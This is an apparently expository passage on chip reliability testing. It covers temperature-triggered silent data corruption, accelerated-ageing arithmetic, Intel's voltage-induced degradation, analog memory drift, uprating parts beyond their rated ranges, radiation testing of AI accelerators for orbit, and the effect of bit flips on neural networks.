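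Operators can test a data hall by cutting part of its cooling while the machines run a disposable job, and recording which machines stop, in what order, and how much work is lost. Heating a single server in a test chamber can't show this.

### Why cold causes failures

Cold silicon carries electrons more easily, which speeds gates up. But the transistors' threshold voltage also rises in the cold, and that slows gates down. Which effect wins depends on the supply voltage. Adding temperature $T$ to the formula for gate delay gives

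$$t_d \propto \frac{V\,T^{1.5}}{(V - V_{th}(T))^{\alpha}}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1.3 and the threshold voltage is 0.35 V at 25 °C, rising by 1 mV for each degree of cooling. These are typical values, not measurements of a particular chip.

| Supply voltage | Gate delay at −20 °C, compared with 25 °C | Gate delay at 95 °C, compared with 25 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 V | 14% shorter | 20% longer |
| 0.5 V | 24% longer | 17% shorter |

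With these constants the two effects cancel at about 0.6 V. Above that voltage, timing is worst at the hottest condition, and below it, at the coldest. Lowering the voltage to save power can therefore change a chip's worst condition from heat to cold. If the drone's processor runs at low voltage and its developers found its minimum voltage on a warm bench, the processor may fail on a winter morning, most likely in the first seconds after power-up, before it warms up.

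Cold also affects the parts around the processor. Batteries and some capacitors deliver current less readily, so the supply voltage dips further when the load rises. Materials that shrink by different amounts strain the joints between them. When someone carries a cold device into a warm, humid room, water condenses on it.

Cold contributed to a fault in some Tesla car computers, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-002* (2025), which Tesla filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. In November 2024 the company noticed a rise in replacements of computers with short-circuited power components. During power-up, current could flow backwards and short the board, which disabled the rear-view camera. Tesla traced the problem to particular software releases on particular hardware, and found that colder temperatures could increase the reverse current. The recall covered 239,382 cars,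 and Tesla estimated that 2% of them had the defect. By the end of December it had 887 warranty claims and knew of no collisions or injuries.

Tesla fixed the fault with a software update that changed the order in which the computer powers up. Computers that had already shorted needed replacing. So a software release had changed the electrical stress on the board, and earlier hardware tests no longer covered that stress.

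In a cold-start test for this kind of fault, the tester leaves the device switched off at its lowest rated temperature until it is cold all the way through, then turns it on. The tester needs to repeat this for each software release that changes the power-up sequence, and on enough units to catch an uncommon defect. If 2% of cars have a defect and every defective car fails the test, a trial of ten cars has an 82% chance of missing the problem. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the tester needs 149 cars.

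### Faulty processors that fail only when warm

The best evidence on how temperature exposes silent faults comes from Alibaba Cloud. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports on 32 months of tests on more than a million server processors, using 633 test programs supplied by the chip maker. About 3.6 processors in every 10,000 silently produced wrong results, roughly a third of Meta's estimate. Tests before the machines entered production caught nine in ten of these faulty processors. The team then studied 27 of the faulty processors closely.

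One of these idled at about 45 °C. In one test program, it made errors only above 59 °C, which is well within its allowed range. Several days of testing below that temperature produced no errors.

On six of the 27 processors, the frequency of errors grew exponentially with temperature. For the processor just described, the data cover 66 to 76 °C, and the frequencies run from roughly 0.001 to 0.1 errors a minute, or from one error every 17 hours to one every ten minutes. That makes a large difference to how long a test must run. If errors arrive at random at a rate $\lambda$, a test of length $t$ catches at least one with probability

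$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

An hour-long test catches the fault about 6% of the time at the lower rate and 99.8% of the time at the higher one. Heating the chip by a few degrees can improve the chance of detection more than running the test all day.

The other 21 processors didn't show this clear relationship, so heat is not a universal trigger. Temperature is also hard to separate from workload, because busy cores run hotter. Wang and colleagues therefore heated the processor by running a stress program on cores they weren't testing, so that the test program barely changed the temperature. Errors still became more frequent as the processor got busier. Programs that triggered a fault also used the defective instruction several orders of magnitude more often than programs that ran it without errors.

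Three of their cases puzzled the team until they looked at temperature:

- One defective core made errors only when other cores were busy, though the defective part wasn't shared. The cores did share a cooler, so busy neighbours heated the bad core.
- One processor failed test Y only if test X had run just before. Test X left the chip hotter than test Y could make it alone.
- After an update to the test software, some errors became rarer, although the tests' logic was the same. The new version ran more efficiently and produced less heat.

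A tester who runs each program alone, on one core, from a cool start will miss all of these. It is safer to preheat the chip to a set temperature before every test, load the neighbouring cores, vary the order of the tests, and record the chip's own temperature reading throughout. Results from before and after a change of test software aren't comparable until someone has checked the temperatures, because a fleet's error rate may fall only because the new tests run cooler.

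Faults that needed a higher temperature also tended to show up less often once the processor reached it (a correlation of −0.83). These faults are the hardest to find by testing. In an extended version of the study, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in Processors for Mitigating its Effects* (2024), Wang and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance which processors have such faults, so every processor would need long hot tests, which harm it. They propose keeping processors cool in service instead, by cutting the workload when the temperature passes a threshold. This avoids errors from faults that need heat, but it reduces computing capacity whenever the limit applies.

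The rate of 3.6 faulty processors in 10,000 is probably too low, because the tests are most likely to miss processors that fail only when hot. All the processors in the study came from one maker and ran in well-cooled data centres. The study can't show whether AI accelerators, which often run at higher temperatures, have more faults of this kind.

### How chips wear out

Heat speeds up most of the processes that age a chip:

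- Bias temperature instability traps charge in the insulating layer of a transistor while a voltage is applied to it. The threshold voltage creeps up and the transistor slows down, though it partly recovers when the voltage is off.
- Hot-carrier damage comes from fast electrons that lodge in the same layer when transistors switch. It also slows them down.
- Dielectric breakdown happens when defects build up in the insulator until they form a conducting path through it.
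- Electromigration is the slow movement of metal atoms along a wire, pushed by the current. It ends in a gap or in a short circuit to a neighbouring wire.
- Thermal cycling cracks solder joints, because the materials on either side expand and shrink by different amounts.

Slow wear reduces margin long before anything breaks. A signal path with a 5% margin when new may have 1% left after four years, and then fail only on the hottest days.

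In the extended study, Wang and colleagues recorded how old 80 faulty processors at Alibaba were when testing exposed them. Of the faults that appeared after deployment, about 94% did so within three years. This is only a rough guide to when such faults appear, and it does not show that processors become safer after three years. Alibaba gives its older machines less work and retires them at about five years, so late faults had fewer chances to appear.

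### Accelerated tests

Makers can't wait years to learn how long a chip will last, so they run a sample at high temperature and convert the result into an expected life in normal use. This is an accelerated test, and the usual conversion is the Arrhenius formula, which comes from the chemistry of reaction rates:

$$AF = \exp\left[\frac{E_a}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_{use}} - \frac{1}{T_{stress}}\right)\right]$$

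The acceleration factor $AF$ is the number of hours of normal use that one hour of testing represents. Temperatures are in kelvin, and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $8.617 \times 10^{-5}$ eV per kelvin. Each wear process has its own activation energy $E_a$, which describes how strongly the process responds to heat.

Suppose the activation energy is 0.7 eV, a common assumption, and the maker tests a chip at 125 °C (398.15 K) that will run at 55 °C (328.15 K). The difference between the reciprocals of the two kelvin temperatures is 0.000536, and $E_a/k$ is 8,123. Their product is 4.35, and $e^{4.35}$ is about 78. A test of 1,000 hours, or six weeks, is then equivalent to about 78,000 hours of use at 55 °C, or nearly nine years.

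The answer depends heavily on the two assumptions that went in. Here is the same test with different activation energies:

| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | What 1,000 hours stand for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 eV | 6.5 | 9 months |
| 0.5 eV | 22 | 2.6 years |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 8.9 years |
| 0.9 eV | 269 | 31 years |

The operating temperature matters as much. If an accelerator runs a training job at 85 °C instead of 55 °C, the factor falls from 78 to just under 10, and the six-week test covers only 13 months of use. A "ten-year life" in a reliability report therefore depends on the assumed operating temperature.

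The number of parts tested also limits what a test can show. If a maker tests 231 chips for 1,000 hours and none fails, an acceleration factor of 78 makes that equivalent to about 18 million device-hours of use. Assuming the failure rate is constant over time, it is then below 128 per billion device-hours with 90% confidence. In a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, a rate at the top of that range would still mean about one failure a month, or one every four days if the chips run at 85 °C.

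Converting test time into service life gives the wrong answer if the test stresses the wrong process. An oven at a steady 125 °C produces no thermal cycling, however long the chips stay in it, so it doesn't test whether joints will crack from cycling. In older chips, hot-carrier damage was often worst in the cold, and a hot test makes those chips look more reliable than they are.

Several failure processes acting at once are harder to notice. Suppose that at 125 °C, 90% of failures come from a process with an activation energy of 0.9 eV and 10% from another with 0.3 eV. At 55 °C, the first process is 269 times slower, but the second is only 6.5 times slower, so the second now causes 82% of failures. An engineer who applied the factor of 269 to all failures would overestimate the chip's life about fivefold.

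Engineers test processors at several temperatures and check that the logarithm of lifetime plotted against $1/T$ gives a straight line. A bend suggests a second failure process, but a process that takes over only below the lowest test temperature will leave the line straight. Engineers also open up failed parts to see what broke. The only real way to detect a process that takes over below the test range is to compare predicted lifetimes with those of parts returned from the field.

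The Arrhenius formula also does not suit the errors at Alibaba. At 0.7 eV, wear roughly doubles in speed between 66 and 76 °C, but the errors of the processor described above increased far more steeply. They also came and went with the temperature. A better explanation is an existing defect, such as a slow signal path, that caused errors once the processor was hot enough.

Testing a chip at high temperature uses up some of its life. Makers sometimes run every new chip hot before shipping so that the weak ones fail early, which is called burn-in. If chips age 78 times faster at 125 °C than at 55 °C, 48 hours at 125 °C ages a good chip as much as about five months at 55 °C.

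### Intel's prematurely aged processors

High voltage ages a chip, as heat does, and makers often raise both in accelerated tests. In 2024, something similar happened in ordinary use. Many desktop computers with Intel's 13th and 14th generation Core processors had become unstable. Intel's *Link to Summary Article for Gen 13/14 K-SKU Desktop Processors* reports that analysis of returned chips showed that an algorithm in the processors' microcode (low-level control software that Intel can update) had been requesting the wrong voltage.

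The excess voltage had raised the minimum voltage the chips needed to run stably. Intel found a significant increase across several cores of affected processors, and said that the effects of repeated exposure to high voltage can add up. A chip that was stable at its rated settings when new therefore came to need more voltage than those settings supplied.

Intel traced the damage to a circuit that distributes the clock signal inside each core and ages quickly at high voltage and temperature. This changed the clock's duty cycle, the share of each period during which the signal is high. Some circuits use both the rising and the falling edge of the clock, so if one half of the cycle gets shorter, signals that must arrive within it are late even though the clock speed is unchanged. Hannaford's *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update* lists four conditions that led to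 the ageing:

| Condition | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Motherboards set to supply more power than Intel's guidance allows | Intel's default settings |
| Microcode that let top models run at high speeds even when hot | Update in June 2024 |
| Microcode that requested high voltages too often and for too long | Update in August 2024, limiting requests above 1.55 V |
| Microcode and motherboard firmware that raised the voltage, especially when the computer was idle or lightly used | A further update, which includes the earlier two |

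The last condition is the most useful for test design, because much of the harmful voltage came while the computer was doing very little. Engineers normally look for ageing by running a chip at full load for weeks, assuming this stresses it most. A test that alternated between full load and idle, and recorded the voltage throughout, would have had a better chance of finding the harmful voltage.

Intel described the August update as a preventive measure for processors that weren't yet showing symptoms. The updates stop the cause of the wear, but they can't restore the margin a worn chip has already lost. An operator who relies on a voltage sweep therefore needs to repeat it as the chip ages.

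### Analog chips whose weights drift

Some experimental accelerators compute inside the memory, which avoids moving a network's weights to a processor and can save a lot of energy. In this method, called analog in-memory computing, each cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance. The cell multiplies an input voltage by its conductance to produce a current, and a shared wire adds up the currents from many cells. If the conductance shifts, the network's weight changes too. Unlike digital memory, which stores each bit as one of two well-separated states and can correct occasional errors, an analog cell has no correct state to return to.

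Phase-change memory sets its conductance by melting part of a small piece of material and cooling it quickly, which leaves that part glassy and poorly conducting. The glass slowly rearranges itself, and its conductance falls. Lombardo, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Cryogenic In-Memory Computing with Phase-Change Memory*, fit the current through a cell at constant voltage with a power law:

$$I(t) = I_0\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{-\nu}$$

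Here $I_0$ is the current at time $t_0$ after programming, and $\nu$ is the drift exponent. Fully reset cells, which have the most glass, had an exponent of about 0.12, so the current falls by 24% with every tenfold increase in time. Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026), in *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, built a cell with a thin conducting layer alongside the glass, so that most of the current bypasses the drifting material. The median exponent over 64 of these cells was 0.006. The table applies the formula to both exponents, starting one second after programming.

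| Time since programming | Current left, exponent 0.12 | Current left, exponent 0.006 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37% | 95% |
| 1 day | 26% | 93% |
| 60 days | 16% | 91% |
| 1 year | 13% | 90% |

Most of the loss comes early. A tester who takes the first reading a day after programming would measure a fall of about half over the following year, although the cell would have lost 87% since its first second.

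Cells with little glass hardly drift, while cells with a lot drift strongly, so the weights change relative to one another and a chip can't correct them just by scaling up its outputs. The new cell drifts so little that this matters much less. Syed and colleagues used their array to multiply a matrix by a vector with more than 5 bits of precision, compared with 3 to 4 bits for earlier chips of this kind. The array had only ten rows and eight columns.

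Ambient temperature also shifts the weights immediately. The glass's conductance follows the same exponential form as the Arrhenius formula. Syed and colleagues measured an activation energy of 0.29 eV for the glass and a mean close to 0.10 eV for the whole new cell. Between 25 and 85 °C, the conductance of the glass would rise nearly sevenfold, and that of a new cell in its reset state would almost double. A chip that passes every test at a constant temperature can therefore give badly wrong results an hour later in a hot car, unless its circuits correct for temperature.

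Hot testing can also mislead here. Lombardo and colleagues tested cells from 5 to 400 K. Above about 350 K (77 °C), some partly reset cells started to crystallise, which made their resistance fall with time instead of rising. An accelerated test in that range would predict drift in the wrong direction for a chip used at room temperature. Cold makes programming harder. The material melts at about 627 °C, and the programming pulse has to heat it to that point from the surrounding temperature, so a pulse tuned at 25 °C falls about 45 degrees short at −20 °C.

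Other analog memories drift differently. In resistive memory, an applied voltage changes a cell's resistance. *VeRA+* (2026) models the drift of these cells as a random shift in conductance with a mean of $0.089 \log(t)$ microsiemens, where $t$ is in seconds. If the logarithm is natural, the mean shift after a day is 1.0 microsiemens and the standard deviation is 0.9. A correction can subtract the mean but not the random variation, because that variation differs from cell to cell.

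Floating-gate cells, like flash memory, store charge on an isolated piece of a transistor. As the charge leaks away, the cells' current rises. Brazzini, Filippeschi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy*, measured such cells for 60 days at room temperature and used the results to simulate two image-classification networks. To counter this change, they tried using a set of sample data to recalibrate the networks' normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between layers. They also tried adjusting the voltage used to read the cells, which corrects the average drift.

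| Days since programming | VGG-10, recalibration only | VGG-10, both remedies | WideResNet, recalibration only | WideResNet, both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | 93.7% | 93.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| 10 | 91.3% | 92.5% | 77.4% | 80.3% |
| 30 | 86.9% | 92.2% | 70.8% | 79.6% |
| 60 | 59.6% | 91.4% | 45.9% | 78.3% |

With recalibration alone, VGG-10 lost about 7 points of accuracy in the first 30 days and 27 in the next 30. A straight-line projection from the first month would have predicted about 80% accuracy at day 60. The cells drifted fairly smoothly, but the network's accuracy fell quickly once the drift passed a certain point. A drift test therefore has to run the network itself for as long as the chip will go between reprogrammings, or at least simulate it with measured drift for that long.

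The networks held up well with both remedies, but for only 60 days and only at room temperature. Both networks are image classifiers, which make one decision per input. A language model adds each word fragment it produces to the text it reads next, and *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) points out that if a drifted weight changes one fragment, the model builds on the wrong text from then on.

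## Deciding whether to run a chip outside its data sheet

Suppose the drone's developers want it to fly in winter at −20 °C and in summer, when the air inside its closed housing reaches 80 °C. The only processor fast enough is rated for 0 to 70 °C. They can look for another part, heat and cool the housing, or test the processor themselves and use it outside that range. Engineers call the last option uprating.

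Uprating means assessing whether a part can do what an application needs outside the maker's specified range. This definition is from an Electronics Cooling article by CALCE, a centre for electronics reliability at the University of Maryland, and much of the method comes from there too. Most chips are rated for 0 to 70 °C ("commercial") or −40 to 85 °C ("industrial"). Aircraft need wider ranges, but *An Avionics Guide to Uprating of Electronic Parts* (Humphrey, Condra and colleagues, 2000) explains that parts with those ranges became scarce when chip makers left the unprofitable military market. The Boeing 777 flies with many uprated parts.

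### Why chips often work outside their range

Chip makers have often used the same silicon for every temperature grade. Intel said in 1990 that it fabricated commercial and military chips the same way, and that the military versions mainly got extra inspection and testing at the end. Such a part gets its wider rating from extra testing rather than from a tougher chip.

The CALCE article also argues that makers set temperature ranges based on performance, not lifetime. Just past the limit, a chip may draw more current or respond more slowly than its maker guarantees, without wearing out any sooner. Makers run life tests at the same temperatures for every grade in a chip family. These examples are from the 1990s, though, and a maker that sorts modern chips by speed or voltage may already have used up part of the margin.

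Wright, Humphrey and McCluskey (1997), in *Uprating Electronic Components for Use Outside Their Temperature Specification Limits*, separate three risks: the silicon may wear out, the package may fail, or the circuit may not perform electrically. An afternoon of testing in a temperature chamber gives evidence only about electrical performance.

### Testing, re-measuring or trading power

CALCE's book on uprating covers three main methods, as well as the testing of whole assemblies. In parameter conformance, the tester tests sample parts at the new temperatures against the limits in the data sheet, such as maximum supply current and signal delay. This is usually the cheapest method, and if the parts pass, the rest of the design can stay as it is. But the result applies only to the sample. By the same arithmetic as for the Tesla computers, 95% confidence that at least 99% of parts would pass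 requires testing 299 parts with no failures.

If parts fail, the tester can use parameter re-characterization, which means measuring how their parameters change with temperature and setting new, looser limits. For example, a memory chip that should respond within 10 nanoseconds might take 12 at 80 °C, and the developers could slow the clock to allow for the delay. This requires more measurements and a redesign, and it leaves the developers with a private data sheet that nobody else maintains.

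Later batches may not match that private data sheet. Texas Instruments once raised a chip's maximum supply current from 30 to 36 mA after moving production to another factory, and issued a notice of the change. It could not warn anyone about changes in values at 80 °C that only a customer had measured. An engineer who uprates a part therefore has to test samples from each new batch and watch for changes of factory or process.

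The third method, stress balancing, trades power for temperature. The junction temperature $T_J$, the temperature at the transistors, is

$$T_J = T_A + P\,\theta_{JA}$$

where $T_A$ is the temperature of the surrounding air, $P$ the chip's power and $\theta_{JA}$ its thermal resistance, the number of degrees by which each watt heats the junction above the air. Suppose the drone's processor draws 10 W and has a thermal resistance of 3 °C per watt. In 70 °C air its junction reaches 100 °C. To keep it there in hotter air, power has to fall to $(100 - T_A)/3$:

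| Air temperature | Highest power for a 100 °C junction |
|---|---|
| 70 °C | 10 W |
| 80 °C | 6.7 W |
| 90 °C | 3.3 W |

Ten extra degrees reduce the power by a third and the speed by more than a third. If 2 W of the original 10 W is leakage, it stays at 2 W because the voltage and junction temperature haven't changed. The switching power then has to fall from 8 W to 4.7 W, which means a 42% slower clock. Lowering the voltage as well would recover some speed, but would require a new voltage sweep.

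According to US Navy (NAVSEA) guidance, a part used above its rated air temperature will in most cases need stress balancing, which means running it at lower power so that the silicon gets no hotter than before. Because the silicon temperature is unchanged, this method also gives the best evidence about the part's life. However, it depends on having the right thermal resistance, which makers usually measure on a standard test board in open air. If a drone's cramped housing raises that resistance to 4 °C per watt, the junction reaches 107 °C at 6.7 W in 80 °C air. The nearby capacitors and voltage regulators still sit in that 80 °C air, and lowering the power does not help with a cold start.

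Testing complete drones would catch problems in how the parts work together, but complete drones are expensive. According to EMILSPEC's copy of a US defence parts guide, this cost can make the sample too small to support any confident statement about reliability. If five drones pass, the developers can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 45%.

Conformance tests and re-characterization don't determine how long a part will last, and manufacturers have disagreed about how use beyond the recommended conditions affects its life. Philips said that exposure up to the absolute maximum ratings would not shorten a part's useful life once it returned to its recommended conditions. Motorola had concerns about long use near those ratings. An engineer who needs a part to work outside its range for years also has to run accelerated tests. Testing does not restore the manufacturer's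 guarantee, and the company that chose an uprated part bears the risk if it fails.

In the thesis *An Uprateability Risk Assessment Methodology*, Mishra (2005) writes that uprating can be slow and expensive, and that some parts may not pass. From 2002, some makers sold "enhanced plastic" parts, some of which had wider temperature ranges. Such a part is worth looking for before uprating. For the drone, a small heater that warms the processor before take-off would probably cost less than qualifying the processor for −20 °C.

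### Radiation

Companies are now doing something close to uprating by running AI accelerators in orbit. Makers designed these chips for cooled rooms on the ground, with a technician nearby. Radiation-hardened chips exist, and Starlink's satellites use some, but *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) describes them as costly, slower and several manufacturing generations behind.

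Radiation affects chips in two ways. Over months and years, it traps charge in the insulating layers, which shifts the transistors' behaviour until the chip stops working properly, so a chip may be fine for four years and fail in the fifth. Engineers call the accumulated exposure total ionising dose and measure it in rads, where one rad is 0.01 joules of absorbed energy per kilogram. A single particle can also leave a dense track of charge that can flip a bit or crash the system at once, and this is as likely on the first day as on the last.

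Google tested its Trillium tensor processing unit (TPU), an AI accelerator, for Project Suncatcher, its research programme on computing in orbit. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team aimed a 67 MeV proton beam at TPUs running at full power with their heatsinks on. The beam came from below so that the main heatsink wouldn't block it. Some programs stressed the memory, others stressed the arithmetic units, and one ran a transformer, the type of network behind language models.

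The team expected a dose of about 150 rad a year in orbit behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminium, or 750 rad over five years. The stacked memory beside the processor was the first part to show irregularities, starting at 2,000 rad, about 2.7 times the mission dose. The other tests kept running correctly up to 15,000 rad, or 20 times the mission dose, though the team tested only one chip to that level.

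The arithmetic logic and on-chip memory were the parts most sensitive to single strikes. The table converts the measured rates into time in orbit at 150 rad a year.

| Event | Average dose per event | Average time between events in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption in a transformer workload | About 17 rad | 41 days |
| Uncorrectable error in the stacked memory | 44 rad | 107 days |
| Host computer crash traced to its memory | 400 rad | 2.7 years |
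| Host computer crash traced to its processor | 450 rad | 3 years |
| System-level crash, per TPU | 5,000 rad | 33 years |

Silent errors, which raise no alarm, are therefore the most frequent event. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate about one per 3 million inferences, at one inference per second, and consider that rate likely to be acceptable. They leave training as an open question, with good reason, because a cluster of 10,000 such chips would suffer a silent error about every six minutes, and each bad value could spread to the other chips. Screening out faulty chips wouldn't help, since the particles strike healthy ones too.

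These are the best public figures for a data-centre accelerator, but the conversion to orbit is rough. The beam delivered between 2 and 1,000 rad a minute, so five years' dose would take between 45 seconds and about six hours. Trapped charge had little time to leak away, which probably made the test harsher than orbit for digital circuits. The chips also hadn't been through years of heat and wear. The effects of single strikes depend on the number and type of particles as well as the dose. Orbit has heavier ions that deposit far more charge than a proton does, so a proton test can miss faults that only those ions cause.

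The orbit may differ too. Google's example design is for a 650 km orbit, while Information Age's *Pings in space* puts the first satellite at 800 km, where there are generally more trapped protons.

NASA has tested smaller AI chips for total dose with a better sample. Casey (2022) used 14 Intel and 14 Google devices, irradiating six of each with power on and six with power off, and keeping two of each as controls. No device changed up to 10,000 rad, and differences appeared between 10,000 and 20,000 rad. With several chips in each group, a tester can tell a weak design from a single weak chip. NASA has also fired heavy ions at the SAKURA-II, a small accelerator from EdgeCortix. The company says the test showed high resilience (Cox, 2026, *NASA Testing Confirms EdgeCortix SAKURA-II Radiation Resilience*), but an engineer would want the error rates.

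Results for one generation of chip don't transfer safely to the next. Chips grew less sensitive to single particle strikes for years as transistors shrank, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that this trend stops beyond the 5 nm generation. Benjamin Lee of the University of Pennsylvania explains in Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* that a smaller transistor needs less charge to represent a one, so a particle can flip it more easily. Lee expects constant error correction to be more of a slowdown than a danger for orbital computing.

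### What has flown

Starcloud, an American start-up, launched the first data-centre GPU into orbit in November 2025. According to Observer's *Starcloud CEO Philip Johnston on Putting the First A.I. Data Center* (2026), its 60 kg satellite carried five NVIDIA GPUs, including an H100, and trained a small language model on Shakespeare. The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation* reports that one of the others, an A6000, failed during launch. Five GPUs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the loss is a reminder that launch vibration is a separate limit.

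Johnston, Starcloud's chief executive, says in Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings* that the H100 hasn't needed a restart, and that the power supply and solid-state drives may need more attention than the chip. The lack of restarts is weak evidence about how well the chip tolerates radiation. If the H100 resembled the TPU, it would crash about once in 33 years, so a few months without a crash would be expected. Only calculations with known answers would reveal silent errors, as with undervolted graphics cards.

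Johnston also argues that a flipped bit seldom matters, because a chatbot writes a different poem each time anyway. But the chatbot chooses randomly between plausible words only after the network has calculated which words are plausible, and a hardware error can corrupt that calculation. Starcloud has tested chips with protons and heavy ions, but keeps some of its findings secret.

Google's first Suncatcher satellite launched on 1 October 2026 with four TPUs and solar panels that supply about 1 kW. By the end of that month, one of the TPUs had run the language model Gemma 4 and sent back a haiku, according to The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026). This showed that the hardware survived launch and works, but the heat and radiation tests had not yet been done, so the evidence for the margin of 2.7 still comes from beam testing.

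### Cooling in a vacuum

A chip that tolerates the radiation can still overheat. There is no air in orbit to carry heat away, so a satellite can lose it only as infrared radiation from its surface. A radiator of area $A$ and emissivity $\varepsilon$ (how well it radiates compared with a perfect emitter) sheds $\varepsilon \sigma A T^4$ watts, where $T$ is its temperature in kelvin and $\sigma$ is $5.67 \times 10^{-8}$. The radiator's temperature takes the place of the air temperature in the formula for the junction:

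$$T_J = P\,\theta + \left(\frac{P}{\varepsilon \sigma A}\right)^{1/4}$$

If a 1,000 W accelerator in orbit is cooled by a radiator with an emissivity of 0.9, and the thermal resistance between chip and radiator is 0.04 °C per watt, a 2 m² radiator settles at 41 °C and the chip at 81 °C. With 1 m², they would reach 101 °C and 141 °C, but the chip would shut down long before that. Sunlight and the Earth's warmth would raise the temperatures in both cases. Information Age reports that a TPU produces over 100,000 W of heat per square metre and that a radiator can shed about 300 W per square metre, so the radiator needs more than 300 times the area of the chip.

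Hotter radiators shed more heat. Johnston suggests using heat pumps that take fluid from the chips at 60 °C and run the radiator at 100 °C. The radiator would then shed 57% more heat, though part of that increase would be the pump's own power. Running the chips hotter would also let the radiator shed more heat, but it shortens the chips' life.

Universe Today's *Robots, Not Astronauts, Will Have to Fix Space Data Centers* reports an estimate by Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, that a 5 kW computing module would overheat in under a minute without cooling. Starcloud's first satellite absorbed heat in a material that melts, so it couldn't run continuously. Google's satellite can run one TPU at a time, for 15 to 20 minutes. TechRadar's *Google's strangest data center experiment is finally leaving Earth* (2026) attributes this limit to heat, while The Vanguard USA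 attributes it to the chip's power demand.

Running a chip in short bursts brings back the fatigue that cracks solder joints, and proton-beam tests don't measure this. A satellite that circles the Earth every 100 minutes and runs its chip once per orbit heats and cools the chip more than 5,000 times a year.

### Choosing what to trust to a commercial chip

*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends deciding which satellite functions need hardened parts and which can run on commercial accelerators with other safeguards. Error correction protects memory, repeated calculation protects critical results, and saved checkpoints limit how much work a crash destroys. Software can also increase checking in the parts of an orbit with more radiation. A wrong label every few weeks may be acceptable when a satellite sorts pictures of clouds, but the computer that fires its thrusters needs a lower error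 rate.

Engadget's *NVIDIA's 'Kyber Galaxy' GPUs* reports that NVIDIA has announced a system of 72 GPUs designed for orbit, with radiation tolerance and recovery from particle strikes, and says it will be ready to launch in 2027. Until NVIDIA states a radiation dose, an error rate and the shielding assumed for both, "radiation tolerance" is not a rated limit, and a buyer has to test the system much as Google tested its TPU.

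## Predicting what a hardware error does to a neural network

A chip with too little margin produces wrong numbers, but the damage depends on which numbers are wrong and how the network uses them. The undervolted RTX 3090 made errors so small that a trained network lost almost no accuracy, while a single large error can make a language model output gibberish. Engineers predict the damage using fault injection, in which they deliberately insert errors into a simulation, a program or a chip and record the results.

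### Why the position of the flipped bit matters

AI accelerators do most of their arithmetic in floating-point formats, which work like scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a mantissa that holds its digits. The bfloat16 format, common in training, has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits. If the sign bit is $s$, the exponent bits read as a whole number $E$, and the mantissa bits as a whole number $M$, the value is

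$$x = (-1)^s \times 2^{E-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{M}{128}\right)$$

This holds for $E$ from 1 to 254. With $E = 255$ the value is infinity if $M$ is 0, and otherwise "not a number" (NaN), which normally marks an undefined result such as 0/0. With $E = 0$ the value is zero or extremely small.

The number 1.0 has $E = 127$ (01111111 in binary) and $M = 0$. The table shows how flipping a single bit changes it and a few other numbers.

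| Correct number | Bit that flips | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Lowest mantissa bit | 1.0078 |
| 1.0 | Highest mantissa bit | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | Lowest exponent bit | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | Highest exponent bit | Infinity |
| 1.5 | Highest exponent bit | NaN |
| 0.5 | Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 2.0 | Highest exponent bit | 0 |

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that flipping exponent bit $j$ (counting from 0) multiplies a number by $2^{2^j}$ if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. The factor is 2 for the lowest exponent bit and $2^{128}$ for the highest. The highest bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2 in magnitude, which includes most of the numbers in a neural network, so flipping it usually makes a number enormous.

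Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, traced one such flip through a running language model. They flipped a bit in a 32-bit floating-point number, a format with an 8-bit exponent like bfloat16's. The flip changed a value of about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷, and the error spread through later calculations until it changed the model's output.

FP16 also uses 16 bits but has only 5 exponent bits, so its worst bit flip multiplies a number by 65,536. Many small processors, perhaps including the drone's, use 8-bit integers, which have no exponent, so one flip can change a value by at most half the range.

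*From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) finds that errors in the lowest mantissa bits are harmless in all 16 models it compares, even when the bits are permanently stuck. Image networks without attention, the central mechanism in language models, show the same pattern, so it seems to come from the number format more than from the type of network.

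The number of wrong values matters too. In FP16, a lowest exponent bit stuck at 1 at most doubles an ordinary number. Perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by a factor of 1.05 when this fault affected 0.1% of stored values, and by a factor of 30 when it affected 5%.

### How a network absorbs or spreads an error

A language model passes each word fragment through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different fragments, and a feed-forward part, which processes each fragment separately. Both add their results to a list of several thousand numbers that represents the fragment. Each result is a sum of many products, so a slight error in one product often disappears in rounding or is too small to change which fragment the model scores highest.

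Normalisation layers, which divide each list of numbers by its root mean square, shrink large errors but can also spread them. Suppose a list holds 4,096 numbers of size 1, and an error turns one of them into 1,000,000. The root mean square becomes 15,625, so the layer shrinks the bad number to 64 and the others to about 0.00006, which almost erases the information they held.

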